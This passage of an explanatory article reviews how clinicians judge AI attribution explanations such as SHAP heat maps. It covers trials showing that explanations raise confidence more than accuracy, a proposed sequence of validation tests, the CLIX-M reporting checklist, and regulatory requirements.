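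A rule that changes the fitted scores can't reduce their mismatch with the network on the sampled inputs, but it could still make an explanation more faithful overall by removing random sampling errors. The experts' ratings can't show whether the rule removed such errors or hid how the network behaves. To find out, researchers would have to check whether the original or the changed scores better predict the network's outputs on new altered inputs.

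### What clinicians trust

Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, varied faithfulness and agreement separately. They asked 22 doctors and 22 computer science students to imagine advising an organisation on whether to adopt hypothetical image-recognition models, all described as 97% accurate. For each model, participants classified an image themselves, then saw a heat map that highlighted either a relevant or an irrelevant area. They also saw a faithfulness score, either very low (such as 0.05) or very high (such as 0.95), which the researchers had taught them to read.

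In one task, distinguishing pneumonia from a collapsed lung on X-rays, the doctors were the experts. In another, the students were the experts because the researchers had taught only them to distinguish male from female butterflies. In both tasks, the experts' willingness to recommend a model depended on whether the highlighted area made sense to them, while the non-experts tended to follow the faithfulness score. A short lesson about butterflies was therefore enough to produce the experts' bias.

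The finding about experts is better supported than the one about non-experts. All the experts' results passed the study's significance threshold of 0.0001, but some of the non-experts' results did not. (The threshold is stricter than necessary, because Han and colleagues give it as 0.05 divided by 36, which is about 0.0014.) The analysis also kept only non-experts who had misclassified all four images in a task. Someone guessing would do that one time in 16, so few people may have remained.

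In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, 2026), fourteen doctors and nurses in Australian intensive care gave similar reasons for trusting explanations. They saw two alerts that correctly predicted a patient would deteriorate, each with conflicting explanations from two attribution methods. For one patient, method 1's top factor was the vital sign that had triggered the alarm, but method 2 did not include it. For the other, both methods included the trigger but ranked it differently.

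One senior doctor preferred method 2 because "it fits with my ground truth". If the doctor meant the first patient, that explanation had failed the only objective check available. Twelve of the 14 participants linked trust to a match with their own thinking. Conflicting explanations did not worry them much as long as the alerts were accurate. This is reasonable because they will examine the patient anyway, but it means that their continued use of a tool does not show that they endorse its explanations.

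Hur and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision behaviour*, found that acceptance also depends on how the advice is presented. Sixty-three surgeons and physicians made decisions about ordering blood products before surgery, then reconsidered them after seeing a computer's advice. They accepted the advice more readily when it came with a clinical explanation than when it came alone or with SHAP scores. This is a good reason to write explanations in clinical language, but it doesn't show that the clinical explanation was closer to the model's calculation.

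### What happens to their decisions

If clinicians could reliably use attributions to recognise a faulty model, seeing the attributions should protect them from its mistakes. *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Jabbour and colleagues, 2023) tested this in a randomised trial published in JAMA. As McKnight's Senior Living reported, 457 clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused patients' acute respiratory failure. They began with two cases without AI, then saw three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. About half of the clinicians also saw image-based explanations.

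Their accuracy without AI was 73.0%. It rose by 4.4 percentage points with the standard model and its explanations, but fell by 11.3 points with the biased predictions. Explanations did not prevent this harm, even though, according to the University of Michigan, where Jabbour worked, those for the biased models visibly highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A reviewer whose only task is to find faults in a model might do better than these clinicians, whose task was to diagnose patients.

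He and colleagues tested wrong explanations of a sound model. They shuffled the features and their contributions for ten cases, and experts confirmed that the results made no medical sense. With these explanations, the AI helped less and sometimes did harm, especially for junior doctors. So some doctors act on explanations that a specialist would reject.

Even good explanations have added little accuracy beyond what the prediction alone achieves. Besides He and colleagues, two other groups tested clinicians in three stages. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, showed clinicians similar parts of earlier ultrasound images as explanations. The other group showed neurosurgeons heat maps, in a study reviewed in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026).

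| Participants and task | No AI | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans (accuracy) | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| 10 clinicians estimating the age of a fetus (average error) | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| 8 clinicians choosing insulin doses (average error) | 1.14 units | 1.01 units | 0.89 units |

The extra gain from explanations was not statistically significant in any of the three studies. The samples were small, so a modest benefit may have gone undetected. But in both of the smaller studies, average confidence rose when explanations were shown, for example from 7.8 to 8.5 on a ten-point scale for insulin doses.

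Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, found the same pattern in a much larger audit of eight versions of Shapley values. The 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews on five datasets covering subjects such as credit, maternal health and fraud. The screen looked the same for every version, and control reviews had no explanation. No version made decisions more accurate, but explanations consistently made people more confident. Standard measures of faithfulness and sparsity (how few features receive most of the credit) did not predict which explanations people found clear. The participants were not clinicians. Still, the eight versions measure different things about the model, and people's confidence does not show which of them is correct.

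It isn't clear whether clinicians know when an explanation has influenced or helped them. In the ultrasound study, those who called the explanations helpful tended to be the ones whose estimates improved. But Nagendran and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, studied 86 intensive-care doctors who chose drug doses. Simple feature-importance explanations influenced the doses no more than the AI's advice alone, and the doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not match how much the explanations influenced them.

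### The case for clinician review

Clinicians are most useful as reviewers when they look for mistakes. Suppose the norepinephrine code has a high score on a ward that never gives the drug. A doctor would notice that something is wrong with the records, while a statistician might not. A radiologist knows that a chest drain is inserted after the diagnosis, so a model that relies on the drain can't help to make it. Aktas and colleagues advise radiologists to watch for heat maps that highlight labels, artefacts or patient identifiers.

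Unlike approval, an objection of this kind gives the developers something to investigate. The data may be faulty, the model may have learned a shortcut, the attribution may be wrong, or the clinician may not know about a real effect. The developers can remove the drain from the image and see whether the prediction changes.

Clinicians are also the right people to judge whether an explanation is usable, and that judgment requires no ground truth. In Rahman's interviews, ten participants wanted information they could act on, such as trends in vital signs. A nurse can't act on length of stay, even though it may predict deterioration.

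Nobody has a list of the true drivers of real deaths, so medical knowledge is some of the best evidence available. A feature backed by decades of research is more likely to matter to patients than one that nobody has studied. But that evidence would be just as strong without the model. The SHAP score is meant to show that this particular model relies on the feature, and the medical research is only weak evidence about whether it does.

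Agreement with clinicians can be evidence that an explanation is understandable and doesn't obviously conflict with medical knowledge. With a good control ranking for comparison, it can also be evidence that the scores carry information about what clinicians consider important. It can't establish that the scores describe the model or that the features cause the outcome.

### The order of the tests

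The order matters because developers who see the clinicians' reactions early can adjust the method until its output looks sensible. The later approval is then partly a result of the adjustment. A sound sequence would be:

1. Ask clinicians to check the data and the list of features for errors before training.
2. Test the model's predictions on patients from another hospital.
3. Test the attribution method against known drivers, for instance with a plasmode simulation, and then fix its settings.
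4. Change the top-ranked features of real patients and check that the predictions respond. Retrain the model to see whether the ranking is stable.
5. Have clinicians write down the features they expect, then judge real and control explanations for individual patients, including the signs and sizes of the scores.
6. Compare clinicians' decisions with the prediction alone, with the real explanation, and with a faulty one.

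A claim that changing a feature would help patients needs a separate causal study, whatever these tests show. If the method fails step 3, clinicians' approval at step 5 can't validate it, because the approved scores are known to miss the drivers. *Clinical XAI*, a tutorial on explaining clinical models, also proposes stages, with effects on decisions coming after a minimum standard of evaluation, and effects on everyday use and patient outcomes last.

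### What reporting guidance asks for

The most specific guidance is the CLIX-M checklist for explanations in clinical decision support, which Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2025), in *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M) for AI-powered clinical decision support*, developed because general checklists such as TRIPOD+AI say too little about how to evaluate explanations. It has 14 items. Several of them separate questions that clinical papers often merge:

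| Item | What researchers should report | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Clinicians' ratings on a four-point scale, preferably from several experts | How they would rate a wrong explanation |
| Correctness | The share of explanations that match ground truth, where it is available | Whether that truth concerns the model, the data or causes |
| Consistency | Agreement across settings and models, including the signs of scores | Whether the methods share a flaw |
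| Causal validity | Whether the method can capture causes, and how the researchers validated this | What to do when no causal baseline exists |

Brankovic and colleagues give the example of explanations that match the ground truth only 40% of the time, although an expert considers their main features clinically relevant. A paper that followed the checklist would report both results. Brankovic and colleagues also state that SHAP and LIME don't establish causal relationships. The blood-glucose study fairly says that its clinician review met the checklist's requirement for plausibility, but its conclusion about mechanisms concerns causal validity, which clinician review is not enough to establish.

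The checklist would be stronger if it asked for a control ranking and specified an order for the tests. For images, its correctness item suggests measuring how well heat maps overlap with relevant regions, but if experts drew those regions, the overlap measures plausibility rather than correctness. Brankovic and colleagues describe the checklist as provisional and plan to refine it with a wider panel of experts.

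Regulators ask for less. According to Aktas and colleagues, the American, Canadian and British authorities published non-binding joint principles in June 2024 that encourage developers to describe a device's intended use, performance and limitations. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output, but it does not prescribe an explanation method. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties until August 2028 for AI in medical devices.
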